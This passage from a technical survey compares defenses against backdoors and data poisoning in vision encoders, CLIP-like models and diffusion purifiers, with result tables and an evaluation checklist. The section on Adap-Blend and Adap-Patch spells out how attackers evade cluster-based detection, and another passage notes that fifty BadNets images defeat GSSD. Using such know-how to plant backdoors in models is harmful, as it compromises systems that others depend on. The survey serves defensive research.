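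Chen, Dong and colleagues tested the repair on ImageNet, with DINOv2 and SigLIP2 as the trusted encoders. Across seven attacks on an encoder trained without captions, the repair cut the average ASR from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Across two attacks on CLIP, the ASR after repair was 0% and accuracy on triggered images was 54.8%. The repair changes every image's features, so false alarms would reduce clean accuracy, but clean accuracy rose slightly for the seven attacks, to 77.5%. The repair worked least well against Noisy-Alignment, a poisoning attack from some of the same researchers, which kept an ASR of 18.2%. Training both versions of the network together lowered this to 4.2%.

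The researchers also prove that, for an ideal energy function, the average gap in energy between mismatched and matched features is at least the mutual information between the suspect and trusted encoders. Mutual information measures how much one set of features reveals about another, so encoders whose features share more information are easier to check. However, the proof assumes that a mismatched set combines features from randomly chosen pictures. If an attacker chooses a target class close to the original one, such as trucks for cars, the features disagree much less than the theorem assumes.

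The trusted encoders have to be clean, and they matter unequally. In a test with four of them, Chen, Dong and colleagues assumed an attacker who could corrupt some:

| Corrupted encoders | Accuracy on triggered images (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP2 | 32.4 | 25.7 |
| DINOv2 and a third encoder, AIMv2 | 49.1 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 4.1 | 70.3 |
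| All four | 0.0 | 100 |

The defense evidently relied on SigLIP2 more than on the others, so adding more trusted encoders does not guarantee that a majority wins.

The repair itself takes fairly little compute because it works on short vectors. With the recommended type of solver, 10 steps took 36 runs of the network, and each image also has to pass through every trusted encoder. Using only two steps preserved accuracy for the poisoned-caption attack on CLIP but reduced it to 11.2% for Noisy-Alignment.

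A defender with two trusted encoders may not need the suspect one. The method makes most sense when the suspect encoder is already part of a working system or is better at some special kind of image. In the second case, though, the trusted encoders may not represent those images well enough to check it. The same concern applies to DEFUSE, which also relies on DINOv2.

The published tests of these three defenses do not include INACTIVE. They should be more likely than DECREE to work against it, because even an invisible trigger has to make the encoder give the image the wrong features, but nobody has confirmed this.

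### Backdoors in generators

A diffusion model used for purification can have a backdoor too. *Watch the Watcher* (2024) showed that an attacker can alter such a model so that it handles ordinary images normally but steers images with a trigger toward an outcome the attacker chose.

Reported scores for detecting backdoors in diffusion models are very high. Elijah (An and colleagues, 2023) reported close to 100% accuracy on hundreds of models and three attacks, and TERD (Mo and colleagues, 2024) reported no errors on clean or backdoored models. Both were developed mainly for attacks in which a trigger in the starting noise makes the model generate a particular image. These scores may not carry over to purifiers, because a purifier receives the trigger in the image it is supposed to clean, and its output may look like an ordinary photograph.

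### Vetting a downloaded model

1. Download the model from its original publisher and compare the file's checksum with the published one. BadEncoder starts from a clean encoder, so an altered copy of a well-known model is exactly what such an attacker would offer.
2. If the source is doubtful, check whether a model from a better source performs well enough. The strongest checks require trusted encoders anyway.
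3. Run a comparison such as DEFUSE or the Platonic defense on several thousand clean images of the kind you will classify. Set the threshold by the number of false alarms you can review. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 images a day produce 100 alarms.
4. Put known backdoors into a copy of a trusted encoder, with at least one patch and one invisible trigger, and measure how many triggered images the check finds at that threshold. A patch search such as DECREE is a useful addition, but passing it says little about invisible triggers.
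5. Train the final classifier on labels and images you trust.
6. Keep the check running after deployment, and record which class the classifier gives to each flagged image. Many alarms for a single class are a reason to take the encoder out of use.
7. For a generator, use the comparison with a second purifier described earlier, and choose one whose generator comes from a different publisher.

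## Judging whether a defense works

Most published results on these defenses come from the researchers who invented them, and a method that looks excellent in one paper can look useless in another. Anyone comparing defenses, or testing one before relying on it, can catch many of the problems with a few checks.

### Read each attack separately

In the 2024 comparison by Sabolić and colleagues, which covers seven attacks on CIFAR-10, DBD's average ASR of 15.05% comes almost entirely from one attack, Adap-Blend. The same pattern holds for ABL, which looks for images that a network learns unusually fast and then trains the network to forget them, and for ASD, another training-time defense. NAD repairs a finished network using clean images.

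| Defense | Average ASR (%) | Highest ASR (%) | Attacks above 10% ASR | Average of the other attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSSD | 0.5 | 1.4 (WaNet) | 0 | 0.5 |
| NAD | 4.3 | 9.5 (LC) | 0 | 4.3 |
| ABL | 12.8 | 81.9 (Adap-Blend) | 1 | 1.2 |
| DBD | 15.1 | 100 (Adap-Blend) | 1 | 0.9 |
| ASD | 28.9 | 100 (Adap-Patch) | 2 | 1.6 |

Leaving out Adap-Blend would move DBD from fourth place to second, so the ranking depends on which attacks the researchers included. The highest ASR and the number of failures are more useful, since an attacker will pick the attack that works.

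Defenses also need to be tested on more than one dataset. With ASD on CIFAR-10, BadNets succeeded only 3.0% of the time and WaNet 1.2%, but on a dataset of 30 people's faces their success rates were 98.1% and 96.5%. ASD still had the highest accuracy of the five defenses on the faces, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure. NAD did not fail outright against any attack on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy fell to 71.3% there under WaNet and to between 50% and 56% on the faces.

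Some researchers merge ASR and ACC into one score. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defenses, use the defense effectiveness rating:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ACC}}) + 1}{2}$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the amounts by which the defense lowers ASR and ACC. A defense that changes neither scores 0.5. Under Adap-Blend, DBD raised the ASR from 64.9% to 100% and lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, which gives (0 − 0.049 + 1)/2, or 0.48. The formula counts any increase in ASR as zero, so a defense that lost the same accuracy without changing the ASR would get the same score.

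Small differences in a results table usually mean little. You can estimate the noise by finding an experiment that a paper reports twice. Sabolić and colleagues report that GSSD with its standard settings has an accuracy of 91.7% under BadNets in the main comparison and 92.4% in an appendix. Under Adap-Blend, the two figures are 92.7% and 91.3%. A lead of one point in accuracy, or a few tenths of a point in ASR, is within that range.

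### Vary the poisoning rate

Most tests poison 10% of CIFAR-10, but BadNets needs only 0.1%, or fifty images. At that rate the ranking nearly reverses:

| Defense | ACC (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 99.06 |
| ABL | 84.3 | 99.51 |
| ASD | 93.1 | 93.43 |
| GSSD | 95.2 | 99.06 |
| DBD | 91.5 | 2.45 |

GSSD's numbers match those of the undefended network exactly, because it found no target class. DBD doesn't need to detect an attack first, because it always discards half of the labels. Sabolić and colleagues write that other leading methods also struggle at this rate, which is true of ABL and ASD but not of DBD. In their later tests, VIBE also stopped BadNets at 0.1%.

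A higher poisoning rate doesn't always help the attacker. Wu and colleagues tried five rates from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10. The ASR left by DBD mostly rose with the rate, as expected of a method that sorts images and misses a few. For defenses that fine-tune a trained network on clean images, including Neural Cleanse, the ASR often rose and then fell. In the one case they examined, the network poisoned at 5% already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. The network poisoned at 10% classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed it more and disrupted the backdoor as well.

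Testing a defense at a single poisoning rate can be misleading, as ABL's results against LC show. ABL sets aside the 500 images with the lowest loss early in training. All of them were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were at 5%. LC alters only images of the target class, so if the rate refers to all of CIFAR-10's training set, a 10% rate means altering all 5,000 airplane images. Hardly any attacker could do that, and ABL failed at the more realistic 5% rate.

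A sensible test starts at the lowest poisoning rate at which the attack still works on an undefended model, then increases the rate. That starting rate has to be found for each trigger, since 50 poisoned images are enough for BadNets, while WaNet reaches only a 60% attack success rate with 500.

### Ask what each method was given

NAD and ASD used a small set of clean images from every class, which is a large advantage, while ABL, DBD and GSSD used none. The supplement to the VIBE paper by Sabolić and colleagues compares VIBE with ANP, which uses clean images to find and remove the neurons that a backdoor depends on. Over four attacks on CIFAR-10, ANP averaged an ASR of 2.1% and an ACC of 90.9%, against 1.7% and 94.1% for VIBE. A defender who has clean images and a trained network might reasonably choose ANP, because it doesn't require retraining.

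Tuning is harder to spot because the details tend to be in an appendix. In the 2024 comparison, Sabolić and colleagues tried five values of NAD's main setting for every attack and kept the best. For ABL, they tried three and kept the one with the lowest ASR. This tuning favored the competitors, which makes GSSD's lead more convincing.

GSSD and VIBE each used mostly fixed settings, chosen in early experiments. VIBE's sensitivity tests covered only BadNets on CIFAR-10, so they don't show whether the same settings suit an attack that behaves differently. Anyone running a new evaluation can check this by choosing settings on one group of attacks and reporting results on another.

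### How the Adap attacks remove the cluster

Many older defenses train an ordinary network on the poisoned data, look for a class whose images form two clusters in feature space, and delete the smaller cluster. This worked so reliably that its users assumed the two clusters would form. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested SPECTRE, the strongest of these methods, on six existing attacks with 150 poisoned images each. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in each attack.

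They reasoned that the cluster appears because the network learns to let the trigger overrule everything else in the picture. An attacker can prevent this with two changes:

1. Add the cover images described earlier, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then has to use the rest of the picture as well as the trigger.
2. Use weak and varied versions of the trigger in the training data, and the full trigger at test time. The correctly labeled images weaken the backdoor, and the stronger trigger makes up for part of the loss. The variety also keeps poisoned images from looking alike to the network.

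Adap-Blend uses 150 poisoned images and 150 correctly labeled ones. It cuts the cartoon into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each of these images at a ratio of 0.15. At test time it blends in all 16 pieces at a ratio of 0.2. Adap-Patch uses 150 poisoned images and 300 correctly labeled ones. It adds one of four semitransparent patches to each of these images and two solid patches to each test image.

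The table shows that Adap-Blend needs both changes.

| Attack | ASR, no defense (%) | Poisoned images removed by SPECTRE (%) | ASR after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blend | 89.0 | 96.4 | 5.7 |
| Correctly labeled images only | 52.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Weak, varied triggers only | 89.0 | 67.3 | 9.1 |
| Both (Adap-Blend) | 76.5 | 6.9 | 69.0 |

Against Adap-Patch, SPECTRE removed no poisoned images and the attack success rate stayed at 94.8%. An attacker who controls under 1% of the data can therefore avoid the separation in feature space that ordinary attacks tend to produce. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defense has to assume something about the data or the attack, because otherwise the task of finding poisoned images isn't well defined.

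The attacks, however, become easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approaches 1,000. Neural Cleanse, which doesn't look for clusters, reduced Adap-Patch's success rate to 2.2%. The result is also less clear on German traffic signs, where SPECTRE missed every image poisoned by ordinary Blend too.

GSSD's 0.2% ASR against Adap-Blend also does not show that it survives an adaptive attack. Qi and colleagues designed Adap-Blend to hide in the features of a network trained on the attacker's labels, but GSSD uses features learned without labels. The 2024 test also used 500 poisoned images, at rates chosen to give the attack its highest ASR, while Qi and colleagues used 150. GSSD works with 500 poisoned images but fails against BadNets with 50, and Sabolić and colleagues do not report testing it against Adap-Blend with 150.

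### Adaptive tests by the inventors

Sabolić and colleagues tested an attack aimed at GSSD. The attacker has the clean dataset, trains a similar encoder and computes an overlay that moves poisoned images toward the average features of airplane images. The ASR was 100% without a defense and 0.27% with GSSD, which classified the attack as disruptive and removed all the poisoned images. The researchers suspect that a trigger strong enough to move images toward the airplanes also makes the poisoned images resemble each other and stand out.

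Sabolić and colleagues repeated the idea for VIBE in 2025, with an overlay limited to 32 of the 255 brightness levels. The attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 0.6% (0.8% in the supplement). The DBD paper had reported a very similar method and result.

These tests are weak evidence that a defense works. All three attacks compute one trigger on the attacker's own encoder and rely on it also working on the defender's. None is designed to fool the later steps, such as GSSD's search for the target class. A low ASR may therefore mean that the defense is strong or that the attack was poor, and people who have just built a defense have little reason to spend months improving the attack.

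GSSD can be defeated by a simpler attack than the one designed to test it. An attacker who knows that GSSD needs to find a target class can poison just fifty images with BadNets. This requires no encoder or computed trigger, and it works 99% of the time. The adaptive test used 10% poisoning, which makes the target class much easier to find.

For VIBE, the CTRL attack provides a check from outside, since other researchers designed it to backdoor encoders trained without labels. Sabolić and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR as the first stage:

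| Method | ACC (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the encoder's features | 81.0 | 64.3 |
| DBD | 51.4 | 30.6 |
| VIBE | 84.5 | 26.8 |
| VIBE, with encoder training designed to resist poisoning | 71.6 | 4.2 |

They conclude that VIBE defends against attacks on self-supervision. It does better than the alternatives, but the attack still works on more than a quarter of images, far above 0.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because the adaptive test used a different encoder. They also found that the CTRL attack stopped working when they saved the poisoned images in the standard format, with whole-number pixel values. A tester who didn't first measure the ASR without a defense could credit the defense with stopping an attack that the file format had already disabled.

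When researchers design a test for their own defense, the test is more believable if the defense fails it, because the failure suggests they looked for a real weakness. For example, ZIP is a purifier that blurs an image and redraws the detail. The ZIP paper reports that attackers who trained on purified images could use ZIP to their advantage.

Inventors' own tests have already proved too weak for some defenses against adversarial examples, which are images with small computed changes that fool an ordinary network. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defenses from leading conferences, although the inventors had tried to test them with attacks adapted to each defense. One was a generative classifier, which picks the class under which an image is most likely, a principle that GSSD also uses. Backdoor attacks are harder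 to tune, because someone who poisons training data has to choose the changes before the network is trained, whereas an attacker working on adversarial examples can adjust an image repeatedly against a finished network. But this difference doesn't make inventors' own tests of backdoor defenses any more thorough.

A better test would let the attacker choose how many images to poison, how many classes to target and whether to include correctly labeled images with the trigger. Someone other than the defense's designers would design the attack. Attacks should also target each stage of the defense separately. If an attack fails even with one stage switched off, its failure against the full defense is weak evidence that it works.

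### Look for results from other groups

In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks and 16 defenses with common code, on four datasets and four types of network, for 11,492 combinations in all. But of the main defenses built on self-supervised features, the benchmark includes only DBD. One of DBD's inventors also leads the benchmark, so its evidence on DBD isn't fully independent. The benchmark leaves out methods that are hard to reproduce, which is understandable but probably makes the field look more reliable than it is.

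Other evidence on DBD comes from papers that compared their own defenses with it. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the released code for this comparison. The table lists the ASRs it reports for DBD on CIFAR-10 alongside those reported by DBD's inventors and two other groups.

| Attack | Huang and colleagues (inventors) | Zhu and colleagues | Xu, Yang and colleagues | Sabolić and colleagues |
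|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.0 | 3.1 | – | – |
| WaNet | 0.4 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Blend | 1.7 | 3.8 | 100 | – |
| LC | 0.0 | 91.1 | 98.3 | – |
| SIG | – | 1.6 | – | 100 |

Zhu and colleagues' results agree with Huang and colleagues' for BadNets and WaNet but not for LC, perhaps because the attacks targeted different classes. Huang and colleagues targeted cats, whose labels DBD mostly discards anyway. Zhu and colleagues targeted airplanes, which are easier to classify, so DBD probably kept the labels of more of the altered images. When they doubled the strength of the disturbance, the ASR fell to 14.9%, which fits Huang and colleagues' view that the disturbance raises an image's loss and so helps DBD detect it. The disagreement over SIG is harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues themselves measured an ASR of 98.5% for SIG on 12 ImageNet classes.

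Scores repeated across papers can look like separate measurements that agree. The GSSD and VIBE papers report identical scores for ABL and ASD on the six CIFAR-10 attacks that both cover, although the papers describe different searches for ABL's setting. The two papers share authors, so these matching scores count as one measurement.

### Strong defenses that use neither kind of learning

A fair test of self-supervised and generative defenses also has to include the best defenses that use neither kind of learning. ASD starts with a few clean images per class and repeatedly re-sorts the training data into trusted and untrusted parts as the network learns. It keeps accuracy high, but both Adap attacks defeat it. Bi-perspective Splitting Defense (2025) also splits the data but doesn't need clean images to start. Neither paper by Sabolić and colleagues includes it, so their results can't be used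 to rank it against GSSD or VIBE.

Zhu and colleagues' method, VAB, needs no clean images either. It trains two networks:

1. The "victim" trains on all the images for one epoch, and from then on only on those it is most confident about. Networks learn triggers quickly, so these are mostly poisoned images, and the victim becomes an expert on the trigger.
2. The "beneficiary" trains on the images about which the victim is unsure. During this training, VAB blends the region that most affects the network's output with the same region of another image, which damages triggers that slipped through.
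3. The beneficiary then labels the remaining images itself, and VAB subtracts the victim's prediction from each label. If the beneficiary labels a stamped frog "airplane" and the victim is 98% sure of "airplane", the label's weight drops from 1 to 0.02. For a clean frog the victim usually guesses wrong, so the label "frog" keeps most of its weight.

Confidence here means low entropy. Entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. With ten classes, it is about 0.08 if one class gets 99% and the others share the rest equally, and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally likely.

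Much of the drop in ASR comes from the blending. With the filter alone, the ASR was 76.7% for Blend and 91.0% for WaNet, and blending lowered these to 1.4% and 25.2%. The full method reduced the ASR to between 0.2% and 1.1% on seven CIFAR-10 attacks, with an accuracy of about 94%. VAB, which has no self-supervised stage, therefore does about as well as GSSD or VIBE on ordinary attacks.

It did worse in the 2025 comparison by Sabolić and colleagues, where the all-to-all attack defeated it. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 under WaNet was only 17.2%, so training had evidently collapsed, perhaps as much because of the settings as the attack.

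### Compare costs on the same hardware

Sabolić and colleagues timed four defenses in 2024, and Sabolić and colleagues timed four in 2025. The table gives total hours, including self-supervised training. (ImageNet here means 30 classes.)

| Defense | CIFAR-10, RTX 2080 Ti (2024) | ImageNet, RTX A4500 (2024) | ImageNet, RTX A4500 (2025) | CIFAR-100, RTX A4500 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 1.3 | 1.2 | – | – |
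| GSSD | 1.7 | 4.5 | – | – |
| ASD | 3.7 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| VIBE | – | – | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| DBD | 5.4 | 10.3 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| VAB | – | – | 51.5 | 2.7 |

VAB was the fastest of its group on small images but by far the slowest on large ones, possibly because Zhu and colleagues used batches of only 16 images on their ImageNet classes. ABL's time covers one setting, and trying three would take about four hours on CIFAR-10. The length of self-supervised training affects running time even more. In an earlier measurement on 30 ImageNet classes, DBD took 62 hours on a Tesla V100 with 1,000 epochs of self-supervised training instead of 100.

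Purification needs no training run on the defender's data if a suitable generator exists, but it adds processing time for every image. At half a second per image, SampDetox's total time would reach GSSD's 1.7 hours after about 12,000 images.

### The main methods side by side

Percentages in the table are ASRs after the defense unless it says otherwise, and the costs come from different hardware.

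| Method | What it needs | Where it did well | Where it failed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBD | Control of training | BadNets and WaNet in two groups' tests; BadNets with 50 images (2.5%) | Adap-Blend (100%); LC in two of three groups' tests | 5.4 h on CIFAR-10 |
| GSSD | Control of training; a single target class | Seven attacks on CIFAR-10 (average 0.5%) | BadNets with 50 images (99%) | 1.7 h on CIFAR-10 |
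| VIBE | Control of training; roughly known class sizes | All-to-all (1.2%); four attacks on CIFAR-100 (0.5%) | CTRL (26.8%); SIG and CLBA (about 14%) | 9.4 h on CIFAR-100 |
| ASD | Control of training; a few clean images per class | Five ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 (at most 3%) | Both Adap attacks (94–100%); BadNets on faces (98%) | 3.7 h on CIFAR-10 |
| VAB | Control of training | Seven attacks in its inventors' tests (at most 1.1%) | All-to-all (92%); Adap-Blend (29%) | 2.7 h on CIFAR-100; 51.5 h on ImageNet |
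| CGD | CLIP, for classes that it recognizes | Eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 (0.2%) | BPP on house numbers (100%) | Under 3 minutes after ordinary training |
| DataElixir | A trustworthy diffusion model | Eight attacks on CIFAR-10 (1.5%) | Triggers hidden in generated images (78%) | Five rounds of denoising per training image |
| BDMAE | About 47 queries per image | Small patches (about 2%) | Overlays on the whole image (97%) | 0.2–0.5 s per image |
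| ZIP | One query; a public diffusion model | Faint overlays and warps (5–9%) | Attackers who train on purified images (75–80%) | 0.35–2.3 s per image |
| SampDetox | One query; a diffusion model for similar images | Ten attacks on CIFAR-10 (3.6%) | Patches in a rival's test (99%) | 0.5 s per image |
| Neural Cleanse | Weights; clean images | Small fixed patches; Adap-Patch (2.2%) | WaNet (98.5%) | One search per class |
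| BTI-DBF | Weights; clean images | WaNet and input-aware triggers (about 1%) | Found no target class for *Checkerboard* | About a minute to train its generator |
| DEFUSE | A trusted encoder; an image generator | Found 93% of BadEncoder's triggered images | Cleaning training data without an extra classifier (stopped one attack of four) | About 20 generator steps per image |
| Platonic defense | Trusted encoders | Seven attacks on one encoder (3.4%) | Corruption of its two most useful trusted encoders (70%) | About 36 runs of a small network per image, plus the trusted encoders |
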